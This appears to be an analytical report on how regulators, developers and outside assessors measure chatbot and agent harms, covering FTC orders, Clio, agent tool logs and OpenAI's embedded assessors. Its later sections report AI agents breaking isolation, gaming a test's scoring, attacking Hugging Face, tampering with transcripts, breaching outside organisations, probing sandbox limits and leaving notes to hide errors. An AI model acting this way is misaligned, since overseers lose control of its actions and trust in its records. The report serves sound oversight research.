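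### What governments have demanded

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion-style chatbots may do to children and teenagers, before and after release. The orders appear to require usage figures as well. PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* mentions monthly counts of complaints by topic and age group, and Bitdefender's *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* mentions statistics on sensitive conversations with minors. With records going back to January 2022, the FTC could compare the seven companies over several years, which no outside researcher can do.

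The public may never see most of this. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and the order says the commission will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The announcement mentions no independent check of the companies' answers. The FTC did not appear to have published any findings by December 2026. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, connects that investigation with AI systems that go beyond their users' instructions.

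Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* reports that in January 2026 a law firm filed a freedom-of-information request for FTC records, including any FTC projections of AI-caused harm to children and teenagers. The firm represented Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide. If the FTC has made such projections, they would be the kind of prior estimate that companies have not published.

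In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The companies had to explain how they protect children from sexually explicit conversations and from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, or face fines. eSafety usually publishes summaries of the replies to such notices, which lets outsiders compare companies' safeguards. But the summaries rely on the companies' own reports, and a description of safeguards doesn't show how often they fail.

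California has gone furthest towards publishing regular figures. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, along with their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must post the data on its website. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require an outside audit of the referral count. It also lets people harmed by a violation sue, so they don't have to wait for a regulator to act, as *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) points out.

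The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because operators don't have to report how many people use their service or how many users in crisis they failed to detect. Suppose two services each have 1,000 users in a suicidal crisis. One detects 900 of them and refers each to a helpline once, and the other detects and refers 100. The second service will report fewer referrals, although it left 900 people without one.

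## What AI agents are used for: company logs and public tool registries

A chatbot can affect people only through what it writes, but an AI agent can also run code, send email or move money. People who warn about agents tend to assume that agents work for long periods without supervision, take actions nobody can undo, and are used where mistakes have serious consequences. Stein (2026) writes in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that agents act "often with relatively little human oversight" and that those with tools for transferring cryptocurrency "can cause immediate, irreversible financial damage". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that "higher-stakes deployments are emerging".

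None of these statements includes a number, so no record could contradict them outright. But usage data can show how much of agents' work fits each description. Anthropic has examined its own logs, and Stein has examined public tool registries.

### How Clio summarises private conversations

Anthropic studies its logs with a system called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, which lets staff analyse millions of conversations without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and where it can go wrong.

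1. **Extracting features.** A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software counts simple things such as the number of messages. The model may invent details or miss sarcasm and slang.
2. **Clustering.** A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups them. Unusual topics can end up in groups where they don't belong.
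3. **Applying minimum sizes.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. This protects individuals, but it also hides rare behaviour.
4. **Describing the groups.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. The title may be too broad, or may fit only some of the group.
5. **Checking privacy.** A model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information. Clio's privacy rules can also remove harmless groups about public figures or organisations.

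Clio then arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy for analysts to browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The 94% figure applies only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. Those questions are harder, and Clio's errors on them tend to overstate problems. Its instructions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude usually finds a fault when asked for one. If a question doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", Claude assigns a problem to every ordinary conversation.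 Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises against using the groups to measure prevalence and recommends multiple-choice questions instead.

The minimum group sizes matter most to anyone auditing a risk, because they can hide rare behaviour. If the minimum were 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, any behaviour below 20 per 100,000 would disappear or merge into a larger group. OpenAI's measured rate for violent wrongdoing by GPT-5.4 was 15.9 per 100,000. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation had broken its rules. Outsiders who see only the published groups could not repeat that search.

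### Anthropic's measurements of agents

For its study of autonomy, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic also analysed sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, where the company can follow a task from start to finish.

Most unsupervised runs in Claude Code are short. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, and found a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Turns can be much shorter than capability tests might suggest, because those tests measure tasks by how long they take a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates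 AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but a model may do that much work in a few minutes. A short turn can therefore still contain a lot of unsupervised work.

People also supervise less closely as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for programmers, who can test an agent's work, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks.

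On the API, Claude itself graded the tool calls:

- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer.
- Nearly 50% were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. Staff checked Claude's grading by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it recorded no human involvement, but sometimes recorded involvement where there was none. Based on the logs, at least a quarter of the calls therefore had no human involvement. Actual oversight could be higher, because some customers may review the work later in systems that Anthropic can't see. By Claude's grading, human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex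 ones.

The 0.8% is a share of individual calls, not of tasks. If a task takes 100 calls and irreversible actions occur at random, the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the real figure should be lower. Anthropic can't calculate the real figure because it can't reliably link separate API calls into one task. Sampling by call also gives more weight to tasks with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, which may lower the measured share of irreversible actions.

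### The UK study of public tools

Stein studied what agents could do by examining the tools available to them. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. Developers package tools into small programs called MCP servers and often publish them. Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein then removed duplicates, unpopular entries and entries that were not MCP servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

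An AI model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or steering a drone. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also classified each server as narrow, such as one for sending cryptocurrency, or general-purpose, such as one for controlling a web browser. Agreement on this classification was only 72%, with a kappa of 0.3, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less reliable.

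Action tools made up 36% of all published tools but a much larger and growing share of downloads.

| Share of downloads | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, all servers | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, servers from registered companies | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |

Most of the growth in action tools came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. These are the hardest to assess from outside, because the same browser tool can fetch either a necessary file or malware.

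Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes a survey of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance was the exception, with more tools than the general pattern predicted. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Because the O\*NET ratings apply to occupations rather than tools, a program that processes medical images gets the high stakes of medicine even if it can't authorise a prescription.

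Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and a download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, each download adds nine uses of action tools to the total, even if the agent only reads files. A few popular browser servers with many action tools could therefore account for much of the rise.

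### Comparing the two views

| | Anthropic | Stein |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Actions that agents took | Tools that developers published and downloaded |
| Whose models | Anthropic's only | Any company's |
| Software's share | Nearly 50% of tool calls | 67% of tools, 90% of server downloads |
| Human oversight | Estimated from context | Not visible |
| Private tools | Included if an agent called them through the API | Missing |
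| Can outsiders repeat it? | No | Yes, largely from public sources |

Programming dominates in both sources, but to different degrees. Downloads overstate programming's share because programmers install tools themselves, while someone who adds a ready-made connector to a chatbot leaves no record in the registries. The share also varies between products, so no single company's logs can represent all agents. In figures that Stein compiled, computing and mathematical work accounted for 58% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, but only 30% of queries to Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity.

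In interactive Claude Code sessions, 99.9% of turns ended within about 45 minutes at the January peak, which contradicts the assumption that agents typically run unsupervised for long periods. The figures don't cover agents that run on a schedule with nobody at the keyboard, so they can't show whether the assumption holds for those. Exposure is also growing. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which ran to April 2026, reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

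Action tools account for 65% of downloads in the public registries, but only 0.8% of calls in the company logs are irreversible. These figures are compatible because action tools include any tool that changes something, and most changes, such as edits to a file, can be reversed. The data support the claim that agents can take irreversible actions but contradict any suggestion that most of their actions are irreversible.

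High-stakes use is harder to judge because the two studies define it differently. Stein treats financial trading as high-stakes and cryptocurrency transfers as potentially irreversible. In Anthropic's data, a group of calls in which agents traded cryptocurrency on their own scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Claude assigned these scores without fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic says they are more useful for comparing actions than as individual ratings. Both studies found some high-stakes use, but it was a small part of the total.

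Serious mistakes can be a tiny share of agents' tool calls and still be numerous. Suppose agents make 100 million tool calls a day, an invented figure. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, 800,000 of them would be irreversible. If 27% of those have no human in the loop, that leaves 216,000. If one in 10,000 of these is a serious mistake, there would be about 22 a day, or nearly 8,000 a year. That is only one call in 4.6 million, so a random sample as large as Anthropic's would have about an 80% chance of containing none.

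### What the logs miss

Analysts never see some customers' conversations. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results, and Clio's safety investigations exclude trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic discards prompts and replies. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5, and began keeping data for 30 days. Anthropic said it made the change because sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and then deleting it misses the pattern.

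Banks and other regulated firms then found they could not use the models. In September 2026 Anthropic offered them a compromise in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee reads them. This is a reasonable way to protect confidentiality, but it makes auditing harder because an auditor would probably need each customer's permission to see the logs, which are likely to include some of the highest-stakes use.

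Open-weight models leave an even larger gap, because anyone can download one and run it on their own machine without the developer receiving a log. People who want to misuse an agent have an obvious reason to run it this way, so the unlogged use may be worse than the use companies can see. Public registries help a little because they count tool downloads regardless of which model the agent runs on, but they miss copies people already have and tools they build privately. AI coding agents are also making tools easier to build. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, and warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents make their own as they need them.

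Logs also don't cover the later consequences of an agent's actions. Anthropic can see an agent order a trade but can't tell whether the trade went through. If an agent deletes a database, the log may record that the command succeeded, but only the customer's records show whether a backup existed and, if not, who lost data.

Testing can make usage data overstate or understate risk. Anthropic can't reliably separate real use from evaluations, and it believes that many of its riskiest groups of calls, such as agents building hidden ways to steal passwords or access keys, were security tests. Including these tests makes customers' use look more dangerous than it is. But customer logs also leave out what happens while a developer trains and tests its own models, so no study of customers' tool calls would have found that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during such a test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic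 laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* notes that METR investigated the hack.

### Letting outsiders query the logs

Outsiders can check a company's figures without taking copies of private conversations. In a secure research environment, the records stay on the company's computers, approved researchers work there, and someone checks what they take out. METR now has a version of this at Anthropic. Six METR employees use Anthropic's hardware and internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

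The three institutions in Anthropic's spring 2026 trial had less access. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Clio to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether the answers made sense. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own data, and staff reviewed every group before releasing the results. The researchers never saw Anthropic's conversations. Anthropic could object on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy, but otherwise had no say over what they published.

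The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding is some evidence for the high-stakes assumption, but it comes from chats rather than agents acting alone, and the person set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations. It also depends heavily on how Claude interpreted "consequential".

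Wording also caused problems elsewhere in the trial. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld the results of one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor phrasing had made them unreliable. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over weeks, but the outsiders could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. The trial also excluded API customers, so nobody could use it to check the 73% or the 0.8%.

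Anthropic also had privacy specialists at Imperial College London attack the results for two weeks. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) extracted medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of Clio and disputes that this audit is conclusive. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical.

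Clio can't offer a mathematical guarantee because its privacy depends on models following instructions. Differential privacy can. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation, and let M be the procedure that turns a set into published results. M is differentially private if, for any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

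The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about a single conversation. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including a conversation makes any result at most about 11% more likely. For a simple count, a company can achieve this by adding random noise that falls between about -30 and 30 95% of the time. An error of 30 would hardly affect a count of the 8,000 or so irreversible actions in Anthropic's sample, but it would make a count of three catastrophic ones useless.

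*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to summaries of chatbot conversations. The system adds noise when it groups the conversations and again when it counts how many are in each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords. Because this second model never receives the conversations, it has nothing private to leak. In a simple privacy test, the system did better than a simplified version of Clio that the researchers had built for comparison. However, the summaries lose detail, and a few keywords are unlikely to describe a new kind of misbehaviour clearly.

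The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.1 becomes 5, and a result could be almost 150 times as likely with that person's conversations as without them. With agents, one customer may make thousands of tool calls, and the company would have to add far more noise to protect all of them together. Privacy losses also add up across questions. A company that promised a fixed limit on the total loss would have to restrict what outsiders could ask, and questions about rare harms would use up the most of that limit because less noise is enough to make their answers unreliable.

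## Outside assessors inside OpenAI: testing claims about internal use

Customer logs don't show what AI models do inside the companies that build them. Developers use their newest models internally, often before release, to write code, generate data and run experiments. Until the summer of 2026, most of what the public knew about the risks of this internal use came from the developers' own assessments. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups examine some of its safety work from inside the company.

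### What the companies said beforehand

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave a verbal rating of "very low, but not fully negligible" to the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff then used most. In its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026), Anthropic again rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026), Anthropic repeated the rating for Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerns about Opus 5.

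The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that that July assessment called the risk very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore believed the risk had risen, but the rating was vague enough to stay the same.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) said that models had "little opportunity to scheme" in seriously harmful ways in the settings where people then used them. This claim was about September 2025, so although it was out of date by July 2026, nothing a newer model did that month could refute it.

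Outside testers had also examined GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a finding from 9 July 2026 that Sol did not appear to pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. The attack began two days later. Apollo's finding could still be correct, because it only compared Sol with older models, which might have done the same thing in the same situation.

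METR came closest to anticipating the Hugging Face attack. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how those models were used and monitored. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and summarises the conclusion that agents inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. The attack partly fits this description, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself but had not authorised what they went on to do.

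### Whether the incidents changed the ratings

In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another managed to exchange messages and began looking for ways to trick the scoring system. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

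At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case that its first search had missed. Anthropic says this case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

These incidents weaken the argument behind the "very low" rating, though they don't strictly contradict it, because the rating was for the risk of contributing to a catastrophe and breaking into a company's servers isn't one. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about Anthropic's later risk report, divides the argument into the claim that the harm from misbehaviour Anthropic has seen is not catastrophic and the claim that models probably don't misbehave in secret. The second claim relies on an absence of evidence, but when Anthropic rated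 Opus 4.6, its files contained evidence of a break-in by an early version of that model that nobody had found.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

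So the company revised its confidence without conceding that the old rating had been wrong. Without numbers attached to the two ratings, nobody outside the company can tell whether the revision represents, say, a doubling of the risk or a hundredfold increase.

The rating also did not cover the kind of risk involved in the four incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive hacking is not among the four threats Anthropic formally rates, although it drove more of the changes in the company's report than anything else. Anthropic had published no estimate of how often its models would break into other people's systems, so there was nothing to compare the incidents with.

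A rate would be hard to calculate even now. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Four cases in 481 million is roughly one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to break into anything. The rate should be based on the number of runs in which a model had internet access and a reason to use it. Anthropic's first-stage scan looked for signs of internet access, so the company may be able to work out that number.

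### How outsiders reconstructed the attack

Three people from AI safety non-profits investigated the attack from inside OpenAI: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI requested the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the attack.

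Under the agreement, METR could not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked.

OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, from 29 to 31 July. It selected transcripts for that visit by searching for signs of an intrusion, and the investigators had about 285 of them by the end of their second visit, in early August. They noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit in mid-August, for a total of six days, and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR says it significantly expanded and revised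 its report as a result. If the investigation had ended after the two planned days, the report would have relied on a sample selected by the company under investigation.

The investigators also had a copy of the main message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

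To check whether they had the right transcripts, the assessors drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 barely supports that conclusion. If all 100 messages could be traced, the rule of three puts the missing share below 3%, but if two could not, the upper limit would be about 6%.

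Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, so three people could not read them in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It says the agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case played down an act that METR considered plainly malicious.

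Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Commenters on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked why the investigators hadn't used another company's model. Doing so would be an easy improvement for the next investigation. A second model might make as many mistakes, but it would be less likely to make the same ones or to favour the models under investigation.

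The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the entries were small and apparently experimental. It looked for subtler tampering and found none, but acknowledges that successful tampering might leave no trace. Besides the usual concern that a company may have altered its records, an auditor of AI agents has to consider whether the agents altered them.

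The commenters mainly criticized the investigation's scope and the company's control over it. One wrote that the investigation was far too small and narrow, and another argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company could cut material from it and refuse access next time. Both objections are fair, but METR established the number of agents, their apparent motives and the sequence of events. Before that, the public had only the companies' accounts.

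### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House AI accord it signed in September. The terms in the table come from OpenAI's and the assessors' announcements, as Zvi and Mother Jones report them.

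| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
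| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, test results and researchers |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will go ahead only if the two agree on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the first assessment with another of about eight weeks in early 2027, whose scope would include how test results affect decisions to release a model.

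Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. By the field's definitions, it is closer to monitoring with outside help, because its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve their models. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment is the most useful for testing risk estimates because it begins by stating four claims. Apollo uses "subversion" to mean a model covertly working against its developers.

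**"Training did not incentivize subversion."** The relevant record is the set of training attempts, each with the model's reasoning and the reward it received. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get these where they are available. For each task, Apollo could compare two averages:

incentive = average reward with subversion − average reward without it

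A positive difference on tasks that the model met often would refute the claim. Impossible tasks deserve the closest look because honest attempts at them always fail, so any cheat that works gets more reward. METR cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR also believes that OpenAI's scoring did not check how agents obtained their answers, so agents could have cheated and still received full marks. ExploitGym was a test, so its rewards didn't train the model, but a training task with the same two faults would be strong evidence against the claim.

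UA.News also reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo would need to find out whether the attempts containing those notes earned higher rewards.

**"Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."** Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. One test that reliably produces subversion would refute this claim, if the assessors and OpenAI had agreed beforehand which tests count as strong. Otherwise OpenAI could dismiss an embarrassing test as unrealistic. The claim also needs to name the models it covers. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models, so a version covering all models is already false.

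A clean result would be harder to interpret, since models sometimes recognise tests. The third claim avoids that problem by looking at real work.

**"Models have not attempted subversion during internal use."** This is the boldest of the four claims, because a single genuine case would refute it. Assessors could look for evidence in the transcripts of agents working for OpenAI's staff, the monitoring system's alerts, and the security team's incident records.

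A case that outside assessors could examine may already exist. On 20 July OpenAI described a new model that could work for long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes the company as saying that its existing evaluations "had not captured" unwanted behaviour it had seen in "limited, monitored internal use". OpenAI paused access to the model, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

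Whether that refutes the claim depends on how subversion and internal use are defined, and on what the assessment covers. If subversion requires an intention to deceive, a model that openly keeps looking for ways around its restrictions may not qualify. If internal use means only work for employees, the Hugging Face attack is excluded too, because it happened during a test. According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, so an assessment that started in August would miss both incidents. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Apollo could ask for the records of all 80 and publish how many it counts as subversion, and why.

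If Apollo finds no case, it can only set an upper limit on the rate, and the limit depends on how much the monitoring misses. If a monitor with sensitivity s finds nothing in n sessions, the 95% upper limit is roughly

3 / (s × n)

Suppose Apollo examines a million sessions and finds no cases. With a perfect monitor, the true rate would be below 3 per million. But in OpenAI's test of its coding-agent monitor, fewer than half of the serious cases scored high enough for staff to read them. If the monitor catches half of all cases, the limit doubles to 6 per million. If OpenAI's staff ran two million sessions a month (an invented figure), there could be up to 12 cases a month even though Apollo found none.

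**"Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable."** The third claim depends on this one, since an empty log is weak evidence if models can subvert their developers without the monitors detecting it. Subversion may never have happened, so ordinary records can't test this claim well. Apollo would have to create cases, for example by training a copy of a model to subvert its instructions and mixing its transcripts with thousands of harmless ones for the monitors to check. The share of these cases that the monitors catch estimates s in the formula above. This estimate may be too high, because a model that developed the behaviour by itself might hide it better than one trained to show it.

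A real case could also refute the claim, if investigators discovered it from network records or an outsider's complaint and then found nothing suspicious in the model's written reasoning. The Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for the claim, because the agents discussed their plans at length and METR could follow much of their reasoning. But subversion can be detectable without being stopped in time. The agents started on 11 July and Hugging Face cut off the last of them on 13 July, so their reasoning was readable for two days before they were all stopped. OpenAI should therefore also have to state how quickly it would detect subversion.

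### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI's control over its assessors' reports has varied by project. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. Later arrangements limited what OpenAI could remove from reports or let assessors say more about the company.

| Project | What OpenAI could remove | What the assessors could say about removals |
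|---|---|---|
| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information | Nothing independently |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Whether anything important to the conclusions was missing |
| Apollo's assessment, agreed in November | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect the conclusions |

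The first row describes a pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while editing, it was thinking about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Every assessor in this position faces the same pressure.

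Apollo's terms are better on paper. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer mentioned an incident that was never logged, for example, readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to the third claim, but not what it was.

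Transluce has a stricter limit. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders have the least other evidence about those models.

A column in Financial Express suggests a sensible compromise. The assessor would control its technical conclusions, the company could correct errors and point out security risks, and an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The published version would still include the conclusions, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement. The column also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence too. Neither company should therefore object in principle.

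For METR, money is a smaller problem than access. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and computing credits. It used about $400,000 worth of credits on the Hugging Face investigation, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI's general policy, set out in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and summarised by Stan Ventures, is to compensate assessors with funding or subsidised computing, and never according to the result. Goodfire's position is more delicate. Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

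Even an unpaid assessor needs the company's permission to come back. Removing that dependence would take a legal right of access or a long contract that the company can't cancel after a bad report.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made the same promise. Many safety researchers think the November agreements break Altman's pledge.

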